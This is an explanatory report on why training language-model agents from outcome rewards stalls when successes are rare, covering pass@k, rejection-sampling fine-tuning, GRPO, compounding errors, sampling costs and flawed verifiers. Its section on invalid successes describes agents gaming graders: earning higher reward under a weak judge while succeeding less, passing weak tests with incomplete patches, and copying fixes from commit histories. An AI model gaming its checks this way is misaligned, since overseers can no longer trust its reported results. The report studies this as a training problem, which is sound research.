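# Sparse successes in specialised agent tasks: why training language-model agents on outcomes can stall

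## Training an agent from the outcomes of its own attempts

A language-model agent is a language model with access to tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Developers use such agents to repair software, search the web and operate graphical interfaces. One way to improve an agent is to let it attempt tasks, check only how each attempt ended, and adjust the model to favour whatever worked. This requires a way to check results, but no human has to demonstrate the steps. On a long and specialised task, however, a model may fail in every attempt its developers can afford to run, and the outcomes then provide little or no information for improving it.

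An agent might be asked to fix a bug in an open-source Python library. It receives the bug report and a copy of the code in an isolated environment. It searches the files, opens one, edits a few lines, runs a script, reads the error message, edits again and submits a patch. Unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour, then run on the patched code. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained agents on tasks of this kind in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, and most of the vocabulary used here comes from their formal description.

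The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's actions and the environment's responses in one attempt. The *verifier*, here the test suite, determines whether the attempt succeeded. The *outcome reward* is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it does not, and earlier steps receive no reward. A patch can pass the tests without repairing the bug, so an attempt is a *valid success* only if it passes and also does what the task intended.

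*Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) singles out two difficulties with this kind of reward. One is credit assignment, or working out which of many steps were responsible for the outcome. The other is exploration, or finding a success in the first place.

How hard exploration is depends on the *success rate* p, the probability that one attempt by a given policy at a given task succeeds. Sampling from a language model involves chance, so a second attempt at the same bug can take a different course. The probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

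pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three short programming problems that their model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to nearly 100%, 84% and 5%. On the hardest problem, even a hundred attempts raise it to only 39%. In practice the probability of success per attempt, p, is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula for at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives figures that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n ≥ k attempts, count the c successes, and compute the share of all selections of k attempts that contain a success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

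Pass@k over a whole benchmark is the average of these curves (*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, 2024), and this average can hide large differences between tasks. Before training, the model that Golubev and colleagues used solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, at the first attempt. With ten attempts per issue it solved 31.0%, whereas it would have solved about 70% if every issue had the same success rate. The successes were concentrated on some of the issues, and more than two thirds of the issues had no success in ten attempts.

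### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The simpler way to train a model on outcomes is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT). Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to grade-school mathematics. They sampled up to 100 solutions per question, discarded those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, removed duplicates that used the same equations, and fine-tuned a model on the rest together with the original worked solutions. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 41.7% accuracy when trained this way, compared with 35.9% when trained on the original solutions alone.

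The method is the same for the bug-repair agent, except that it uses trajectories instead of solutions. Golubev and colleagues ran an open-weight model of 72 billion parameters ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the trajectories whose patches passed the tests, which were 6,548 of about 72,000, or one in eleven. They then trained the model for a single pass over this set, skipping the turns in which the agent had issued a malformed command. Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11% to 20%. Some of this gain probably came from better formatting, because badly formatted commands had been the untrained model's main problem.

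The attempts can come from a different model than the one being trained. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 491 successful trajectories from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on them raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark from 7.0% to 20.6%. A stronger model has a higher p, so it finds successes that the model being trained would miss. This eases the shortage of successes as long as some stronger model can do the task.

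### Group relative policy optimisation

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, again for mathematics. It works in a loop. In each round the policy makes a *group* of n attempts at one task, the verifier scores them, and each attempt i receives an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the group:

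A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i and std is the standard deviation. The group's average reward is the baseline. PPO, the method GRPO is based on, instead trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the bug and two patches pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token the agent wrote in the two passing trajectories and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the six failing ones, a third as strongly. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so the update reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer. If no attempt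 had passed, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero.

To keep each update small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the attempt was sampled. For the same purpose, some versions also add a penalty that discourages drift from a fixed reference model. The updated policy then makes the next group of attempts.

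In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare each attempt with the mean of the other seven in its group instead of the mean of all eight. With this version of GRPO, they raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 27.9% to 38.9%; the model has 4 billion parameters. Golubev and colleagues started from their RFT model, used groups of ten, and went from 20% to 39%. These results show that outcome-only training can work on tasks with dozens of steps, provided that some attempts succeed.

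The signal is still coarse. If the agent finds the right file early but gets the edit wrong much later, the update makes both actions less likely.

### Imitation for comparison

The main alternative is to imitate human demonstrations, which is called behaviour cloning. An expert carries out the task, software records each action, and training raises the probability of that action in that situation. Every step provides a training signal, even if the model could not have solved the task by itself. The drawback is the expert's time, which grows with the length of the task. Existing records are of limited help. Pan and colleagues point out that the training portion of SWE-bench contains the finished patches but not the steps developers took to write them.

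*DeepSeekMath* describes all of these methods with one update rule, which multiplies the direction that would make a trajectory's tokens more likely by a coefficient. For a human demonstration, the coefficient is 1. In RFT, it is 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. In GRPO, it is the advantage plus a term for the penalty, and it can be negative. From the group of eight above, RFT would learn from two attempts and ignore six, while GRPO would use all eight. In the paper's mathematics experiments, GRPO did better than a form of RFT that kept sampling from the updated policy, which in turn did better than ordinary RFT.

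### The claim and its premises

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, set imitation against "outcome-driven sampling", their name for RFT, GRPO and similar methods. They call dense human annotation prohibitively expensive for tasks that take days or months. Outcome-driven sampling, they write, "often collapses due to the rarity of valid positive trajectories". They offer this as motivation for APOLLO, their system for collecting trajectories under occasional human guidance, and in its support they cite one work, a 2025 proposal by Soham Sane for a variant of GRPO. Their experiments compare ways of collecting data and do not measure how rare successes are. The claim is plausible, but it needs evidence from elsewhere. It breaks down into three premises:

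1. Valid successes are rare on long, specialised tasks.
2. The methods learn only from successes, or from the contrast between success and failure.
3. The sampling that developers can afford does not find enough successes.

The conclusion needs all three, and any one of them can fail on its own. How rare success is varies by degree and depends on the policy. The 72-billion-parameter model of Golubev and colleagues initially failed in almost nine out of ten attempts, yet training more than tripled its score. A model that succeeded once in ten thousand attempts would have far fewer successes to learn from.

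The premise about learning applies to particular methods, and failures can still contain useful information. A rejected patch produces failing tests and error messages, but Liufu and colleagues note that ordinary GRPO training does not use them to guide later attempts. After a failed attempt, their variant restores the code to its original state, shows the agent the rejected patch and the test output, and lets it try again. Both attempts count in the update. First-attempt success was 41.7%, a modest gain over the 38.9% achieved with ordinary GRPO.

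Whether sampling finds enough successes depends on how many attempts a developer can run. At a success rate of 0.005, one success takes 200 attempts on average, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 600. Running that many attempts at a short mathematics problem takes little compute, but Fu and colleagues say that generating and evaluating one attempt at a long-horizon task may take days or even weeks. If each attempt took a day, a single successful example to train on would take 200 machine-days on average.

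### Three things called collapse

Researchers use "collapses" for several different events. For RFT, it most naturally means that no attempts succeed. If no attempt at a task passes, the fine-tuning data contain nothing from that task, and the model learns nothing about it.

In GRPO, the counterpart is a zero gradient, or *advantage collapse*. When all the attempts in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are all zero, and the group affects the policy only through the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (a rollout is one sampled attempt). It also holds when all of them were right, so a zero gradient alone does not show that a task is too hard.

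In the remaining sense of collapse, a policy narrows to what it already does. *RAGEN* (2025) describes an "Echo Trap", in which agents start with varied reasoning but end up repeating fixed phrases. The usual measure of this narrowing is entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many options and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained web-research agents on tasks with up to 75 rounds of tool use and saw entropy drop sharply while reward could still improve. Falling entropy can also be a good sign, since a policy that has found the right approach should become more certain of it. *Long-MDR* therefore uses the term collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward.

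Tracking entropy can also fail to reveal the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found agents whose reasoning varied from one attempt to the next but hardly depended on the task. They connect this failure to the zero gradient. When they sorted tasks by how much the rewards varied within each group, the part of the update that came from the reward shrank as that variation fell, while the part from penalties and entropy bonuses stayed the same size. On tasks where nearly every attempt fails, the update comes almost entirely from these penalties and bonuses, which push toward reasoning that ignores the input.

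Narrowing can occur even when successes are not scarce. Tai and colleagues saw it after their agent had learned useful behaviour. On mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO made the model's most frequent answer right more often without raising pass@k, as one would expect if the policy merely concentrated on solutions it could already find. But reinforcement learning does not always cause narrowing. In the software agents of Golubev and colleagues, pass@10 rose from 43.0% to 58.4% during reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues blame rarity, so their sentence makes most sense as a claim about empty sets and zero gradients.

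Researchers have tried changing how attempts are sampled, which tasks the agent trains on, what help it gets and how it is rewarded. Sampling more attempts, or more varied ones, gives the agent more chances to succeed without making the task easier. Easier tasks raise the success rate, as do hints, partial solutions and human guidance during training. Rewards for partial progress give failed attempts different scores, so a group of attempts can produce a gradient even when none of them succeeds.

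## Why successful attempts are rare on long, specialised tasks

The usual explanation for low success rates on long tasks is that small risks of error multiply. Suppose a task takes T steps, the agent gets each step right with probability q, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent of one another, the success rate is

p = q^T

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 8% of its attempts at a 50-step task and about 0.6% of its attempts at a 100-step task. So an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail almost every time. Cutting its error rate per step from 5% to 1% raises its success rate on the 100-step task to about 37%, which is about sixty times as high.

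Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to data from METR. This research organisation times skilled humans on software and research tasks and records how often AI agents complete them. Ord measured task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Under this assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about one in a thousand ten-hour tasks. Ord's curves fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own, but he called the result only suggestive and ran no formal comparison.

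The formula assumes that every mistake is fatal, that steps are independent of one another, and that all tasks of a given length are equally hard. None of these assumptions is quite true of real agents, and some of the differences make success more common than the formula predicts.

### Recovery and clustered mistakes

Agents sometimes repair their own mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 attempts at software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the attempts that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software repair but only 19% in terminal work. Treating every mistake as fatal is therefore far too pessimistic for software repair, but only slightly too pessimistic for terminal work. Rahman and colleagues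 attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test or an error message exposes a bad edit that the agent missed. The two domains also differ in their tasks and models, so feedback may not be the whole explanation.

Mistakes also cluster. In terminal work, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one. At these rates, an agent errs on about 11% of its steps overall. If errors were independent, about 2% of 33-step attempts (the average length in that domain) would be error-free. With clustering, about 17% would be, assuming that each step depends only on the one before. Calculating q^T from the average error rate can therefore make error-free attempts look much rarer than they are.

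Reliability per step can also fall as a task gets longer, which has the opposite effect. The clearest evidence is from a toy problem without tools. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a model with 8 billion parameters chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next step. When the chain was 24 steps long, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a chain of 48, it got them right in only 573. A second model lost even more accuracy when its chain grew from 48 steps to 96. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the loss in the first model and about half of it in the second. The experiment did not test agents that use tools, but a value of q measured on short tasks may be too high for long ones.

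### Averages that hide easy and impossible tasks

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute falls as it gets further into a task. Hamilton fitted a curve with one extra parameter, k, which equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is less than 1 when the rate declines. For most AI agents, k was about 0.6. On a task ten times as long as those it completes half the time, an agent would succeed in 0.1% of attempts if its failure rate were constant, but in about 6% if k were 0.6.

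The better fit does not show that agents become more reliable during a task. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 1% per minute on some tasks and 10% per minute on others. Nearly all its successes on long tasks will come from the easier kind, so the average failure rate will seem to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Zhao proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve of success against task length as an agent that becomes more reliable, so even a perfectly measured curve cannot distinguish the two explanations.

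Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence, and they show that an AI system's success rate varies a great deal between tasks that take humans equally long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's records of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if a system's success rate depended only on how long a task takes a human.

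For training, the distribution of successes across tasks matters more than the average success rate. Successes may be concentrated on some of the tasks, as in the results of Golubev and colleagues, and further attempts at tasks the agent never solves add no successes. In the experiments of *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then attempted each of those 83 tasks eight more times and succeeded in 10 of 664 attempts. Eight failures do not prove that a task is impossible, since an agent with a 10% success rate would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. But if success rates on those 83 tasks had typically been near 10%, the extra attempts would have produced about 66 successes instead of 10.

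Agents can also perform inconsistently on specialised tasks. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit. In 30.6% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it often carried out that step in another run of the same task; for ten of the models, this happened more than half the time. More attempts can produce successes when, as here, a model can perform a step but does so inconsistently, but they help little when the agent lacks a crucial piece of information.

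### Missing knowledge and mistakes that surface late

A task can be nearly impossible because it is specialised, even if it isn't especially long. Suppose an agent has to train a model with an unfamiliar software library that works only if the user changes one undocumented setting. If the agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 99 ordinary steps right, but only a 1% chance of guessing the setting, its success rate is 0.99^99 × 0.01, or about 0.4%. Doing the ordinary steps perfectly would raise that rate to only 1%, while knowing the setting would raise it to 37%.

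The information an agent lacks is often specific to one organisation or system. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 trajectories from web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. One agent had to list the customers who had "churned", or stopped using a service. It counted anyone who had not logged in for 30 days, but the organisation defined churn differently. Another agent assumed that every table in a database had a column recording when each entry was created, and kept writing queries that used one. An agent can be good at writing database queries without knowing how an organisation defines churn or which columns its tables have, although it can look up the columns.

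Wang, Bai and colleagues also lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. As tasks grew, failures of planning and memory, such as losing track of an instruction, came to dominate. Rahman and colleagues likewise traced 46% of first mistakes to reasoning or planning. They found that setup faults, such as assuming a tool or software version is installed, cluster early in a run. In both studies, language models classified the mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two of these models agreed fairly well on broad families of mistakes but poorly on the finest categories, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any detailed ranking.

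An early mistake may cause no visible trouble until much later. One of the database agents deleted a backup before it had finished transferring the data, so it could not have recovered if the transfer had gone wrong. In the software and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, 84.1% of the failures ended on a step that looked correct by itself. The share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Many late steps in a failed run are therefore reasonable responses to a situation the agent has already spoiled. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so even a perfect method for finding the first error would leave many failures unexplained.

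### TravelPlanner and the need to satisfy every requirement

Some tasks are hard because a result counts only if it meets every requirement. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies agent training in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. A simple request might be a three-day trip for one person on a fixed budget. A harder one might cover seven days and three cities for two people who want to avoid flights and stay in private rooms where they can smoke. The agent has six tools for searching a local database of cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. It writes an itinerary in prose, a separate language model converts it into a structured format, and a program checks the result.

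The program checks the plan against eight commonsense rules. For example, everything in the plan must exist in the database, no restaurant may appear twice, and each stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights. It also checks the traveller's demands, called hard constraints, which can cover the budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and transport. For each of these two groups, the micro score is the share of checks the plan passes, and the macro score is 1 if the plan passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The attempt succeeds only if both macro scores are 1.

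Wu and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on 1,000 tasks before giving them any training in travel planning:

| Model size | Commonsense checks passed | Hard-constraint checks passed | Successful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 30.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 billion | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 7 billion | 55.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The largest model passed 55.8% of the commonsense checks but produced only about one successful plan in a thousand. If it had passed each of the eight checks independently at that rate, it would have passed all eight in about 0.9% of its plans. It did so in only 0.1%, perhaps because there were one or two checks it nearly always failed. The models also met almost none of the hard constraints, so most of their plans were far from succeeding.

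Larger models did better but still failed most of the time. Wu and colleagues report a success rate below 15% for Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model of early 2026, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking solved 21.1% of a separate set of 180 tasks. Task length explains little of this failure. On similar tasks, the successful DeepSeek attempts that Wu and colleagues kept averaged only 9.2 tool calls. An agent that made each call correctly 95% of the time would make nine correct calls in a row in 63% of its attempts. The difficulty that remains is combining the results into a plan that breaks none of the rules.

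Newer models score higher but have the same problem. On *TREK* (2026), a different travel-planning benchmark, GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 tasks, while the median model managed 6.6%. GPT-5.6 avoided invented facts in 94.9% of its plans but met all of the traveller's needs in only 50.7%, and this weakest requirement limited its overall score. Similarly, on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, the best performer, Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77.4% of the available credit but passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

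### What one success costs

The cost of finding a success depends on the success probability p and the price of an attempt. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software. Each of 17 models attempted each task once, with a limit of 90 minutes in most cases. An average run took 239 turns and 88.9 minutes, and cost an estimated $10.79.

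The grading programs gave partial credit, and Li and colleagues counted a run as a pass if it earned at least 95% of the available credit. The average pass rate was 6.4%, and the best model, Grok 4.5, reached 28.3%. If a pass required full credit, the average fell to 3.2%. These rates count all recorded successes, valid or not, so the rate of valid success cannot be higher. The rates are low partly because Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks until they were challenging for a strong model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

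Running out of time, which q^T leaves out, caused 79% of the failures. The runs that timed out had earned only 10% to 35% of the available credit on average, depending on the model, so a few more minutes probably would not have been enough for most of them to pass. Ninety other runs earned between 75% and 95%, compared with 50 that passed, and in 14 cases an agent stopped on its own after earning at least 75%. An outcome reward would give all these failed runs zero, the same as a run that achieved nothing.

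At p = 0.064, one success takes about 16 attempts on average, or roughly $170 and 23 hours of running time. At p = 0.001, it takes 1,000 attempts, or about $10,800 and 62 days. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the cost. A 95% chance of at least one success would cost about $500 at the higher success rate and $32,000 at the lower one.

Training needs more than one success. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned their software agent on 491 successful trajectories, and collecting that many at these prices would cost about $83,000 at p = 0.064 and $5.3 million at p = 0.001. The prices include no discount for text that a model has already processed, so a developer running its own model might pay much less. But the calculation also assumes that every task has the same success rate, and if some tasks are impossible for the agent, money spent on them produces no successes.

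The choice of model changes the cost even more than its price per attempt suggests. Dividing what each model spent on all 46 tasks by its number of passes gives the following figures:

| Model | Passes | Cost per attempt | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | $10.95 | $39 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | $6.13 | $94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | $21.14 | $139 |
| Hy3 | 1 | $3.62 | $167 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | $25.77 | $1,185 |
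| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $9.94 | no passes |

Hy3 cost the least per attempt but four times as much as Grok 4.5 per pass. Several of these figures are based on only one to three passes, so they could change greatly if Li and colleagues repeated the test.

Shorter tasks of the same general kind are far cheaper. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) results from October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 87.64% of the tasks. Each attempt took about six minutes and cost about $0.50, or less than $0.60 per success.

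### Success rates belong to a policy and a task

Because p depends on the policy as well as the task, the same task can be out of reach for one model and easy for another. The 7-billion-parameter model that solved one TravelPlanner task in a thousand had a success rate about 200 times lower than the DeepSeek model's, but it exceeded 60% after training. Across the 74 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, scores at release ranged from 5.1% for GLM 5.2 to 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the models also ran in different agent software. By late 2026, three newer models had passed 60% on the next version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* ranking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score at 67.2%. Published success rates soon go out of date, although this rise does not measure progress alone because the two versions are different tests.

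Models do not always fail on the same tasks. On the 250 security-repair tasks of *CWE-bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, passed only some on 44 and failed every attempt on the remaining 68. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of those 68 at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved 17 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A developer training GPT-6 Astra could therefore have used Claude Opus 5.5's successful attempts at those 33 tasks.

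## When a recorded success is not a valid one

The cost estimates above count every passing attempt as a success, valid or not. Invalid successes make up a larger share of the passes when true successes are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of 1%, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt but also 2% of the failures. It accepts 10 correct attempts and about 20 wrong ones, so only a third of the recorded successes are valid. The same verifier at other success rates gives these results:

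| True success rate | Valid successes per 1,000 attempts | Wrongly accepted failures | Valid share of recorded successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 14 | 95.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 5% |

A wrongly accepted failure is a *false positive*, and a wrongly rejected success is a *false negative*. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes verifiers for coding tasks by the rates of these two errors. If α is the share of failures that the verifier accepts and β is the share of correct attempts that it rejects, then

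valid share = p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

When attempts rarely succeed, the verifier's false-positive rate α must be well below the true success rate p for most recorded successes to be valid. False negatives are less damaging. A verifier that rejects half of all correct attempts doubles the number of attempts needed for each valid success it records, whether successes are common or rare.

In the 1% example, rejection-sampling fine-tuning would train the model to imitate about 20 wrong attempts and 10 right ones. GRPO would also reinforce wrong attempts. A group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one valid success and about a 15% chance of containing at least one false positive. If a false positive is the only pass in its group, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a valid success would.

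A verifier that records failed attempts as successes does more harm when it repeatedly accepts the same kind of failure, because the policy learns to produce that failure. If its mistakes are random, the accepted failures have little in common, and their effects on the policy partly cancel out over many updates.

### Failures that pass

Weak tests cause repeatable grading errors, because an incomplete repair that passes once will pass again. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software tasks meant to be longer and more realistic than those in SWE-bench Verified. In 9.4% of the tasks, the main flaw human reviewers named most often was that the tests check too little of the requested feature. A review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had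 flagged, so they may have missed other tasks with weak tests. The audit did not measure how many passing patches were wrong.

An agent can also learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained agents that operate live websites from screenshots. Most such tasks have no test suite, so a second model read each trajectory and judged whether it had succeeded. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without training it for the role, the agent earned higher training rewards than under better judges, which would have made this run look the best on reward alone, but it succeeded much less often when tested.

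Sometimes an agent reaches the right result in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was repairing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past code changes. Training on such attempts would reward recalling or looking up an existing repair, which does not help with bugs that nobody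 has fixed yet.

An agent can also pass by luck. Blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, and a correct guess earns the same outcome reward as a soundly reasoned answer.

### Correct work that fails

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the tasks in training and partly because the tests rejected correct work. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

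- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. One task asked for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct repair that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. The tests for one mathematics library covered three separate bugs, although the description mentioned only one.
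- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages apply to tasks that were hard for o3, and the rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower. But this report is about tasks with few successes, and some of those look hard only because their tests are wrong. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. They could account for at most a quarter of the issues that Golubev and colleagues' untrained model never solved in ten attempts, so most of those failures need another explanation.

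OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after its second audit. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the human reviewers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI says many of the flaws arise because both benchmarks reuse old code changes, and developers wrote the tests for those changes to check one particular solution. Training tasks collected from the same kind of project history probably have similar flaws.

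A test that only some correct repairs pass can do more harm than one that no attempt can pass. Suppose four of eight attempts repair the bug, but only one happens to use the function name that the tests require. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and gives the other three correct repairs −0.38, the same as the four attempts that failed to repair the bug. If only one attempt in the group is correct and it fails the tests, the group produces no gradient.

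### Crashed servers and broken tools

An attempt can also fail because the system running it breaks down. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Explore More, Drift Less* with CANOPY, a protocol for training agents on outcome rewards alone. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps. Because the agent can run any code, it can cause many of the same crashes as a faulty server, so the protocol has to distinguish crashes caused by the agent from those caused by the system.

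If the agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory, the attempt scores zero like any other failure. If the server reports a fault of its own, for example because another attempt on the same machine used up the memory, the protocol discards the attempt before calculating any advantages. If it discards one of eight attempts, GRPO compares the other seven with one another. Discarding the attempt after calculating the advantages would leave a false zero in the group's average.

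The rule for assigning blame is a heuristic. If a crash that the agent caused is wrongly attributed to the server, a real failure is removed from the group and the agent looks better than it is. Pu and colleagues did not record how many attempts they discarded, so the effect on their results is unknown. They report that earlier runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed, while comparable runs after they stabilised the servers reached 73–74%. This gain came from the whole set of repairs, including better isolation between attempts, and they could not say how much came from removing false zeros.

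*MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar rule for agents that operate phones and desktop computers. It excludes attempts affected by system failures, invalid states or timeouts from the group's statistics and the update. Such faults can account for a large share of failures on live websites. When Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by their trained agent, they attributed 51 to access or environment problems, such as blocked pages, 27 to faulty reasoning or losing track of requirements, and 9 to badly defined tasks or mistakes by the judge.

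Individual tools can also fail. Wu and colleagues studied the effect of such failures by training a model with 3 billion parameters on TravelPlanner. In each training run, every tool call had a fixed chance, from 0% to 10%, of returning only a message that the tool was unavailable. When the trained agents were tested with every tool working, success rates changed little for those trained with failure rates of up to 5%. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the final success rate was clearly lower.

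If 10% of calls fail, an attempt with nine calls has a 61% chance of at least one failure, compared with 37% if 5% fail. The agent can repeat a failed call, so one failure does not necessarily ruin the plan. If it does, the verifier correctly rejects the plan, but the update also makes the sensible actions before the failure less likely. The experiment began with a model that succeeded 12.2% of the time, and it gave separate rewards for satisfying all the commonsense rules and for satisfying all the traveller's demands. It therefore does not show how a 5% failure rate would affect an agent that rarely succeeds and is rewarded only for the outcome.

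### How much error training can tolerate

The most detailed experiments on verifier errors used short programming problems and no agents. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Python exercises with three unit tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a group of attempts together, with a fixed probability. At probabilities up to 20%, the trained model scored within 1 point (out of 100) of one trained on correct results. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and large from 40% upward. These estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

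Training survives so many errors because they weaken the average update without reversing it. Inverting a group's results changes each reward r to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the correct one. When e is 20%, the update has 60% of its normal strength on average.

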